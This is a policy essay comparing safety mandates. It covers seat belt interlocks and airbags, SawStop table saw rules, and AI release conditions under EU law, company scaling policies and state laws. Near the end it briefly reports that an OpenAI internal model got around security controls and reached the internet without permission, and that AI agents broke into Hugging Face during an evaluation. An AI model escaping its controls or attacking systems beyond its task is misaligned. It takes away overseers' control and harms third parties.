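Carmakers had to fit seat belts from 1968, but few people wore them. Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study that Congress requested, cites a survey of drivers of 1968 to 1971 models in which at most 16% wore only a lap belt and at most 6% wore a shoulder belt too. NHTSA therefore wanted "passive restraints" that protect people automatically, mainly airbags but also belts that move into place when the door closes. The technology wasn't ready, so from January 1972 the agency let carmakers install a warning light and buzzer instead. Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it.

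The ignition interlock was a stopgap that would be harder to cheat, because it checked that the driver sat down before fastening the belt. According to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Ford's Lee Iacocca championed it and NHTSA opposed it, ruling in 1971 that a device forcing people to act was not "passive". The agency nevertheless added it as an option that October, after Ford officials met President Nixon and political pressure followed. Other carmakers were less keen, and NHTSA later rejected several companies' petitions to drop it.

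In December 1972 a federal court struck down the test for airbags and automatic belts because the crash dummies were not uniform enough. The ruling left the interlock in place and made that option almost universal.

NHTSA had done little to find out how drivers would react. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, which used rental cars:

| Belt use in | No reminder | Light and buzzer | Interlock |
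|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars, before the rule | 23% | 49% to 51% | 56% |
| Cars in six urban areas, 1972 to 1974 models | 23% | 25% to 28% | 59% |
| Cars in 19 cities, 1973 and 1974 models | Not reported | 28% | 67% |

In the rental trial, buzzers seemed nearly as effective as interlocks, probably because people rarely tamper with a car they have rented. In ordinary traffic, the buzzers had almost no effect. A third of the drivers in each group of the trial said they would disconnect the system in their own car, which the agency could have taken as a warning.

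Many drivers disconnected their seat belt interlocks. In some models they only had to unplug a connector, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. Sensors in the passenger seat sometimes mistook a bag of groceries for a person and kept the car from starting, and the button for bypassing a faulty system could fail too. By March 1974, a motorist had received a commercial offer for a device that defeated the interlock, and a member of Congress had asked NHTSA about it, according to the agency's reply (Schneider, 1974, *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*). The early gains in belt use shrank as more people disconnected the system.

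Others wrote to Congress. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. The final law followed in October 1974. It barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to comply, and limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. It also forbade dealers and repairers to disable safety equipment, except interlocks and buzzers, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974).

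Safety advocates had estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. That would have required most drivers to leave the devices connected, and too few were doing so. But the eight-second reminder that replaced interlocks saved few lives. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of rental drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

### What the interlock did to airbags

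The House amendment would also have barred the government from requiring airbags, though apparently few members noticed. The final law still let NHTSA require them but gave Congress 60 days to veto any such rule. Time magazine expected airbags to cost about $200 a car as standard equipment, while Iacocca thought they might sell for $335 as an option.

In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, concluded that passive restraints were feasible and affordable, and estimated that they could prevent about 9,000 deaths a year. He still declined to require them because he feared another revolt, and proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, reopened the question within four months and ordered passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 models. Adams argued that drivers had hated the interlock because it made them do something, which an airbag does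 not.

Adams was probably right. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over devices or laws that forced people to buckle up. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, Chief Judge Wright (1979) upheld Adams's rule but rejected his claim that the law did not require him to consider public acceptance. Wright reasoned that a safety system is hardly "practicable" if it annoys motorists so much that they disconnect it.

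The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981, and the Supreme Court held the cancellation unlawful. In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a more cautious version. It covered 10% of each company's cars in the 1987 model year and all new cars by September 1989, and it let companies choose between airbags and automatic belts. Dole rejected an airbags-only rule partly to avoid a "backlash". In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court described the resulting mix of devices as a way to build the public confidence needed to avoid another "interlock-type fiasco". Congress eventually required airbags in all cars, starting with the 1998 models.

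The interlock was therefore one of several causes of the long delay in requiring airbags. The court ruling on crash dummies came before any driver had encountered an interlock. Coleman's decision lasted only months. The 1981 cancellation happened mainly because carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with detachable belts. The interlock's clearest effect was to make the 1984 rule more cautious. Some of that caution was justified on other grounds, since by April 2000 investigators had confirmed 158 deaths caused by airbags.

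Dole's rule also offered to drop the requirement if states containing two-thirds of the population made people wear belts, so carmakers lobbied hard for such laws. The states never met the condition, but belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992. That was about the level reached in 1974 with interlocks, which Americans had rejected, though they accepted police enforcement of belt use a decade later.

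Mashaw and Harfst see the interlock as part of a broader retreat. NHTSA lost six of the first ten court cases over its rules, and after 1974 it issued few ambitious ones. It turned to recalling defective cars, and later to requiring equipment that manufacturers were already installing. Such requirements seldom provoke a backlash, but they also seldom change much. Of 18 life-saving car technologies that the agency linked to its standards, 14 were already in at least half of new cars when the standard took effect.

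### A saw that stops at a finger

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a table, and the user pushes the wood into it. In 1999 Stephen Gass, an American patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for it called SawStop, which runs a weak electrical signal through the blade. A hand absorbs much more of the signal than dry wood does, and when the signal drops, a spring drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within about five thousandths of a second, so the user usually gets only a nick. Each stop uses up the brake cartridge and generally ruins the blade, so false alarms are expensive.

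American emergency departments treated about 26,500 table saw blade injuries in 2017, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Nearly all were to fingers, and about 2,800 were amputations. The industry's voluntary standard has required a better guard on new saws since 2010, but CPSC found no fall in injuries between 2010 and 2021. The guards may still have helped, because the largest saws last more than 20 years on average and older ones were still in use. CPSC's study of 2017 injuries suggested that saws with the new guard might be somewhat safer, but guards had not solved the problem.

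Gass first tried to license his brake to the large manufacturers. Ryobi nearly reached an agreement in 2002, but none of them adopted the brake. Their objections included the cost, false alarms and the royalty. Gass and his partners arranged for a factory to make their own saws instead. In April 2003 they also petitioned CPSC to require that saws reduce or prevent blade injuries. As a new entrant, their company, SawStop, had no sales of ordinary saws to lose, and a mandate could bring it royalties or customers.

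### A performance standard with one supplier

The rule CPSC proposed in 2017 was a performance standard that manufacturers could meet by any method, not only SawStop's brake. When a probe standing in for a finger approached the blade at one metre a second, the saw could cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. But if one firm's patents cover every affordable method, a performance standard gives that firm the same power as a design standard that names its device.

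Bosch had built a rival saw, the REAXX, and SawStop filed a patent complaint against it in July 2015. In January 2017 the US International Trade Commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and barred it from importing and selling the saw. Less than four months after that ruling removed SawStop's main competitor, another federal agency, CPSC, proposed its rule requiring a safety system.

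Suppose a buyer thinks an ordinary saw is worth $500, and the saw sells for $200. The buyer would pay up to $100 extra for a patented brake that costs almost nothing to make. If both kinds of saw are on sale, the patent owner can charge at most $100 for the brake, because at any higher price the buyer would choose the ordinary saw. If the law bans ordinary saws, the buyer's only alternative is no saw, and the owner can charge up to $400 for the brake. Even a buyer who likes the brake could therefore reasonably oppose the mandate.

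Governments can limit this power by requiring licences or capping prices, as California did for used-car exhaust devices, or by waiting for the patents to expire. In February 2024 SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, told CPSC that the company would voluntarily give up a key patent to the public if the agency's rule took effect. Other manufacturers answered that SawStop held many more patents. The offer would have helped, but SawStop could still have sued a rival that designed a new brake, as it sued Bosch.

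The danger of a monopoly was shrinking by then, though. The CPSC noted in 2023 that two patents related to the technology had expired. The Felder Group, a maker of woodworking machines, had also introduced a system that senses an approaching hand through an electric field around the blade. Two electromagnets then repel each other and throw the blade below the table before it touches the skin. But Felder offered this only on its most expensive sliding saw, which did little for buyers who wanted a cheap one.

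Price was a separate problem that no patent pledge could fully solve. Small "bench" saws made up about 79% of sales, and the cheapest cost $129. CPSC said the rule could add hundreds of dollars to the price of a saw, according to Carrier Management (2025). The agency expected the rule to prevent or reduce the severity of about 49,000 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments, and to bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. Even if the benefits exceeded the costs nationally, an occasional user might be unable to afford a new saw. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, also objected. Its *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) called the agency's analysis of the effect on small businesses deficient.

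CPSC voted 3–1 in October 2023 to publish a revised proposal, but it never issued a final rule. In August 2025, under new leadership, it said it would withdraw the proposal. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said CPSC would not adopt rules that "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". A German group, TTS Tooltechnic Systems, had bought SawStop after the 2017 proposal. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, also urged CPSC to drop the proposed rule. The National Consumers League objected, saying that blade injuries cost society more than $4 billion a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

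The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, and any new attempt must begin with a new proposal, according to the Federal Register (2025). CPSC appears not to have issued one by late 2026. SawStop's saws remain on sale, so the failed mandate did not keep the safer saws off the market. The patents and the licensing dispute did more to limit their spread, and would have done so without any proposed rule.

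### When ordinary products become grounds for a lawsuit

American courts put pressure on saw makers even without a mandate. In many states, an injured user who claims that a product's design was defective must show that the maker could have used a reasonable, safer alternative. SawStop gave people who lost fingers to any ordinary saw an obvious alternative to cite, when previously they could cite little beyond a better guard.

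Carlos Osorio made this argument after injuring his hand on a Ryobi saw in Massachusetts in 2005. He had been cutting without the guard, but his lawyers contended that Ryobi should have used a flesh-sensing brake, and Gass testified for him. In 2010 a federal jury in Boston awarded Osorio $1.5 million. Ryobi's side appealed, arguing that the verdict in effect treated every saw without the brake as defective. The appeals court upheld the award in *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), holding that the jury could balance the brake's extra cost and weight against the injuries it would prevent.

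Verdicts like this can encourage a company to adopt the brake, but the prospect of them can also make it want the brake kept off the market. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 ordinary saws a year, and 50 injured users sue it for $200,000 each. If nobody sells a saw with a brake, each user has a 5% chance of winning, and the claims cost the manufacturer an average of $5 a saw. Once somebody sells one, the chance rises to 30% and the cost to $30 a saw. The manufacturer should then install a brake that prevents all these claims if it adds $20 to the cost of a saw, but if it adds $150, the manufacturer will keep selling ordinary saws and pay the claims.

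In both cases the first sale of a safer saw leaves the manufacturer worse off, by $15 a saw in the first case and $25 in the second. Liability therefore works like an availability trigger, even though no legislature wrote one. As with New Jersey's gun law, one company's product launch imposes a cost on all the others. But under liability, customers keep the right to buy the ordinary product, so they have much less reason to join the opposition.

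SawStop accused the industry of acting on this motive. In 2014 it sued the major saw makers, alleging that they had agreed at a 2001 trade meeting not to adopt its brake, because if one company did, the rest would be sued for leaving it out. A trial court dismissed the case. In *SD3 v. Black & Decker* (2015) an appeals court revived the boycott claim against several companies, but SawStop lost because it had sued too late. No court decided whether the companies had made an agreement. They may not have needed one, since each could have decided on its own that it was better off without the brake.

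Whatever the manufacturers wanted, they could not stop Gass from selling saws himself, and his saws then helped Osorio win. Yet the verdict did not lead manufacturers to put the brake in most ordinary saws. CPSC's 2023 market survey found only a few new products with such systems. This fits the second case in the example, where the extra liability is large enough to make a company resent the safer product but too small to make the company copy it.

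A mandate can also remove this pressure. Alexis Geier was seriously injured in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving it out. The Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four. Dole's rule had given carmakers a choice of devices and time to introduce them, partly to avoid another interlock revolt, and the majority held that a jury could not in effect require airbags at once. In dissent, Justice Stevens argued that a jury should have decided whether the case for airbags was already obvious by 1987.

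## Which AI rules make release depend on safeguards?

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has barred companies from putting an AI system on its market if people can readily use it to make fake sexual images of real people and the company has not taken adequate steps to prevent this. Few other AI laws in force tie release so directly to a safeguard. Most require developers to label what their systems produce or publish their safety plans. Developers set the strictest conditions on the most advanced models themselves, in policies they can change.

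| Rule | What starts the duty | Can it stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on systems that make sexual fakes | Fixed date | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate | In force |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Fixed dates | Yes | Begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU duty to mark AI-made content | Fixed dates, with a feasibility limit | Yes, in principle | In force |
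| California AI Transparency Act | Fixed dates | Partly | In stages from August 2026 to January 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Risk levels that each developer defines | Yes, for companies that signed | In use |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies | Dangerous capabilities | Only if the company decides so | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Size of the training run, and revenue | No | In force |
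| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | No | Begins in January 2027 |
| California's SB 1047 | Size and cost of the training run | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Listed traits of a system | Yes | A bill in Congress |

### No safeguards, no sale

The ban on sexual fakes is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It covers systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such material, unless the company has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests refusal training, output filters and abuse detection, among other methods, but lets companies choose their own, which makes the ban a performance standard.

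A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or makes it sufficiently unlikely. A company that invents a better filter could therefore raise the standard for itself and everyone else, as could happen under the American pollution rules that required the best available technology. But adding a filter to an AI service usually costs far less than refitting a factory, so a company probably has less reason to hide a better filter than a better pollution control.

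No official has to approve the safeguards before a launch. The company judges them first, and a regulator may disagree later.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder to regulate this way. The European Union expects safeguards to withstand foreseeable workarounds that need no "significant technical modification" of the system. Someone who retrains a downloaded model until it stops refusing banned requests has probably made such a modification, so the developer may not have to prevent it. That keeps open-weight image models legal but leaves one of the easier ways around the ban available.

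### The trigger that lawmakers removed

The AI Act's largest set of release conditions, which covers "high-risk" systems, has not taken effect yet. These systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must manage its risks, check its training data, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. These requirements are broad, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the European standards bodies to write detailed technical standards. Under the law, a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement.

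The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Many of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, so companies might have to comply without knowing exactly how.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. They would begin six months after confirmation for listed uses such as recruitment, and twelve months after for AI in regulated products. The proposal also set final dates by which the duties would begin even without the standards, as FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches* explains.

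Under New Jersey's gun law, one company's launch could impose a duty on all its competitors. The Commission's trigger carried no such risk, because it depended on instructions for complying, not on any company's product. But companies' experts sit on the committees that draft the standards, and slow drafting would have postponed the duties. The long-stop dates limited how long the duties could be postponed.

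The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected the trigger, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines*. The final regulation sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These were the latest start dates in the Commission's proposal, so lawmakers gave up the chance of an earlier start. Under that proposal, if the Commission confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the standards were ready, the duties for listed uses would have started on 1 June 2027, six months sooner.

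That chance was slim, because by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only the quality management standard and were still working on the rest. Fixed dates also let companies plan, whereas under the trigger they might have had only six months' notice.

The European Union says it delayed the requirements because late standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar reason, that companies should have the standards before the requirements begin. But the dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies will have to manage without them or persuade lawmakers to grant another delay, as American carmakers did in the 1970s.

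In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament said it aimed to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Some critics object to keeping those provisions. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels has only gained time.

The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their providers later change the design significantly. A company with an old recruitment tool could therefore have a reason to leave its design unchanged, as gun makers did with the exempt pistols on California's roster. The later start gives companies more time to release systems before the cut-off. But software providers usually need to update their products more often than gun makers do, so the exemption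 may not last as long.

### Marking what AI makes

The AI Act also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the cost and the state of the art. A provider might hide a pattern in an image's pixels or attach a signed record of where the file came from.

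The feasibility clause works partly like an availability trigger. Text is hard to mark because rewording can destroy the mark, so the law may not require much today. If someone develops a mark that survives rewording, the same clause will require more, without a new vote or a countdown. The American rule on medical needles worked similarly, by requiring employers to consider whatever safer devices were on the market.

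Systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately. Older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). This four-month exemption is much shorter than the decade in which California let gun makers keep selling old pistol designs. Such a short exemption is practical partly because a company can update an online service for all its users at once.

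The duties in California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, start on a fixed date. The act applies to developers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. Text is exempt. The duties were to begin on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved them to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's marking duty began.

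The amendment also extended the law to other companies. From January 2027, large online platforms must let users see the origin information attached to a file. Sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required marks, also from January 2027. From January 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let buyers attach origin information to genuine pictures.

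Of this law's rules, the one for download sites comes closest to making release depend on a safeguard. It puts a duty on the sites that distribute models, much as New Jersey's gun laws put one on gun shops, but a site can remove an unmarked model and keep the rest of its business.

Supporters of marking want people to be able to tell real recordings from fake ones. The main practical objection is that a determined forger can strip the marks or use a system that never adds them. The law then mostly labels honest users' work, and people may wrongly trust an unmarked fake. Having cameras mark genuine pictures could help, since viewers could then look for proof that a picture is real.

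### Policies that developers write for themselves

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when tests show that an AI model can do something dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company policy of this kind in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI.

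The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept a promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

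The policy still links capabilities to safeguards. A model crosses one threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it will keep or improve its existing protections for such models. These include filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and measures to prevent theft of the model.

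Another threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to have doubled the overall rate of AI progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, if training runs normally become 9 times more effective in a year, they would have to become 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

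The second test compares progress with what would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross this threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Earlier that year, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the previous version of the threshold, but said that reaching that conclusion required more subjective judgments than it would like.

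Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. If they justify going ahead mainly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve. The policy requires an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the research threshold and the company has removed important information from its public risk report.

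Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, lists three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It notes that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, but management decides.

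OpenAI soon had to deal with the higher level. On 7 August 2026, it announced that its tests could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The model soon reached the public anyway, and by October an engineer had used GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter to one of Napoleon's generals (AFP, *‘Mixed feelings’*, 2026). A capability trigger can delay a release, but only until the company is satisfied with its safeguards.

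The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers, and also for AI that could manipulate people on a large scale. Early-warning tests are meant to show when a model is approaching one of these levels. Before general release, the company argues in writing that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and an internal body reviews this "safety case."

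All three companies therefore judge their own tests, which gives them a possible reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities.

### When a rival is careless

The three policies also account for competitors with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind has described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them may depend on what other developers do.

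Anthropic doesn't need a clause like OpenAI's because it no longer promises to meet the full standard alone. Instead, its policy describes two situations in which it would do more. If it had, or was about to have, a model past the research threshold, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risks were contained. If all the competitors with such models had strong safety measures, it would match or exceed those measures, again delaying if necessary. But with several companies close together at the front, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of such a lead. The second commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model lacks strong safety measures.

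Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI finds this argument uncomfortable but reasonable, because it considers an honest statement of limits better than a promise the company would not keep. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared.

The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest when a rival's unsafe model is just as capable and already public, since anyone the careful company refuses can use the rival's model. The argument is much weaker when the careful company's model is more capable, because releasing it with weaker safeguards would give attackers new capabilities. OpenAI's promise to check the effect on overall risk should identify such cases, provided OpenAI checks honestly.

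Companies can also hold back when their policies don't require it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January or later, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the decision as a pause in general releases, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports a delay in training. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

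Both companies say that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem worried, at least that day. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers had all endorsed slower progress in September. But the endorsements do not oblige any of them to wait for the others.

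### Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns similar ideas into commitments to a regulator. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. Developers that sign it must assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must define levels of risk in advance, usually by what a model can do, and explain which levels they consider acceptable. They may release a model or continue developing it only if they judge its risks acceptable.

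The code comes closer to a legal bar on release than the companies' own policies do. The Commission's AI Office can question a developer's reasoning, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for these models. The code also generally calls for independent evaluators. But each company chooses its own risk levels, so two companies could make different decisions about releasing equally dangerous models.

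Companies don't have to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did, while Meta refused, saying it went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Companies that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way. Signing has limited legal benefit, the European Parliament notes, because only official standards bring a presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for these models.

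### What American states settled for

In 2024, California nearly barred developers from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill, SB 1047 by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have required developers to test a model before release and to be able to shut it down.

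Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought companies should not decide alone whether to take such risks. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules. Other opponents feared for open-weight models, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded or easily predict what those people will do with them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His objection has some merit, since training costs are only a rough guide to danger. But regulators can measure those costs before a model exists, unlike its capabilities.

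A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The law requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but it does not say which risks are too great for release.

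A company's promise can therefore become enforceable under SB 53, though the company can change the promise if it publishes its reasons. Enforceability gives companies a reason to promise less. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its document in May. It applies the relevant parts of the company's Preparedness Framework, while the full framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The separation may be only administrative, but it could prevent the state from enforcing the more ambitious promises.

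New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only with changes that removed this ban and made the law similar to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

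### Proposals to go further

Amodei now wants federal law to do more than SB 53. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, and limits on the speed of development. One limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. The wait would begin when the company finished training the more powerful model, and would apply even if nobody outside the company could use it. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day version itself.

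Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws on the most advanced models. But he thinks even the best of Anthropic's current safety practices are "woefully inadequate", which makes them a poor basis for an industry standard.

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause development of advanced AI. Sanders calls AI a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026), objects that the bill would cover systems people already use.

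Two lawsuits from November 2026 could impose conditions sooner. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

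Four days later California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI* that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim is narrower than the nonprofits' and concerns an attack that has already happened, so a court may find it easier to decide.

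In cases like these, a developer that had complied with a federal AI law might try the defence that worked for Honda in *Geier*, the airbag case. Amodei wants to prevent this. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

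## Can a weak safety requirement make AI less safe?

A weak safety requirement can, in theory, make AI less safe. Suppose a law sets a safety standard for companies that adapt general-purpose AI models, such as a firm that turns one into a medical screening tool, but not for the model's developer. If the standard is slightly lower than what the two companies would have achieved anyway, the developer can cut its own safety work and leave the other company to meet the standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) worked out when this would happen in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Nobody appears to have shown a real developer doing this, and a rival theoretical model from October 2026 suggests that the problem disappears if customers pay developers differently.

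New Jersey's gun law gave companies and shops a reason to keep a safer product off the market. In the AI case, the product goes on sale and everyone obeys the law, but the product is less safe than it would have been. Weakening the requirement would have given smart-gun opponents less to fear, but it wouldn't help here, because the harm comes from a requirement that is too weak.

### Two companies share the work

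A general-purpose developer, G, builds an AI model and brings its safety to a level b0. A specialist, D, adapts the model for a particular use and raises its safety to b1. Customers pay more for a safer product, so it earns revenue of r × b1. G gets a share d of that revenue and D gets the rest. Each company pays for its own safety work, and doubling the work quadruples the cost. Their profits are:

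G's profit = d × r × b1 − c0 × b0²

D's profit = (1 − d) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)²

Here c0 and c1 measure how expensive safety work is for each company.

D moves last. One more unit of safety brings D extra revenue of (1 − d)r, while the cost of that unit, 2c1(b1 − b0), rises as D does more. D stops when the two are equal, after adding (1 − d)r/(2c1). It adds this amount however much G has done, so G knows that each unit of its own work will raise the final level by one unit. By the same reasoning, G contributes dr/(2c0). Without regulation, the product therefore reaches

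b1 = dr/(2c0) + (1 − d)r/(2c1).

If r, c0 and c1 are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and safety is 0.5. Each earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

### A floor that lowers safety

Now suppose the law requires D's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.45, which is below the 0.5 the companies already reach. If G does no safety work, D must do all of it or abandon the product. Doing it all would cost D 0.2025 and bring in 0.225, so D would comply and make a small profit. G would also receive 0.225 and have no costs, leaving it with more than the 0.1875 it earned before. G therefore stops its safety work, and the product's safety falls to 0.45.

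G couldn't have gained this way without the law. D would have added only its usual 0.25, and G's profit would have dropped to 0.125.

By the same calculation, floors between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire. If G does nothing and D just meets a floor of t, G earns 0.5t. That is more than the 0.1875 G earns by carrying on as before only if t is above 0.375, so lower floors change nothing. D can afford to do all the work if 0.5t is at least t², which is true up to t = 0.5. The most harmful floors are just above 0.375, where safety falls by a quarter.

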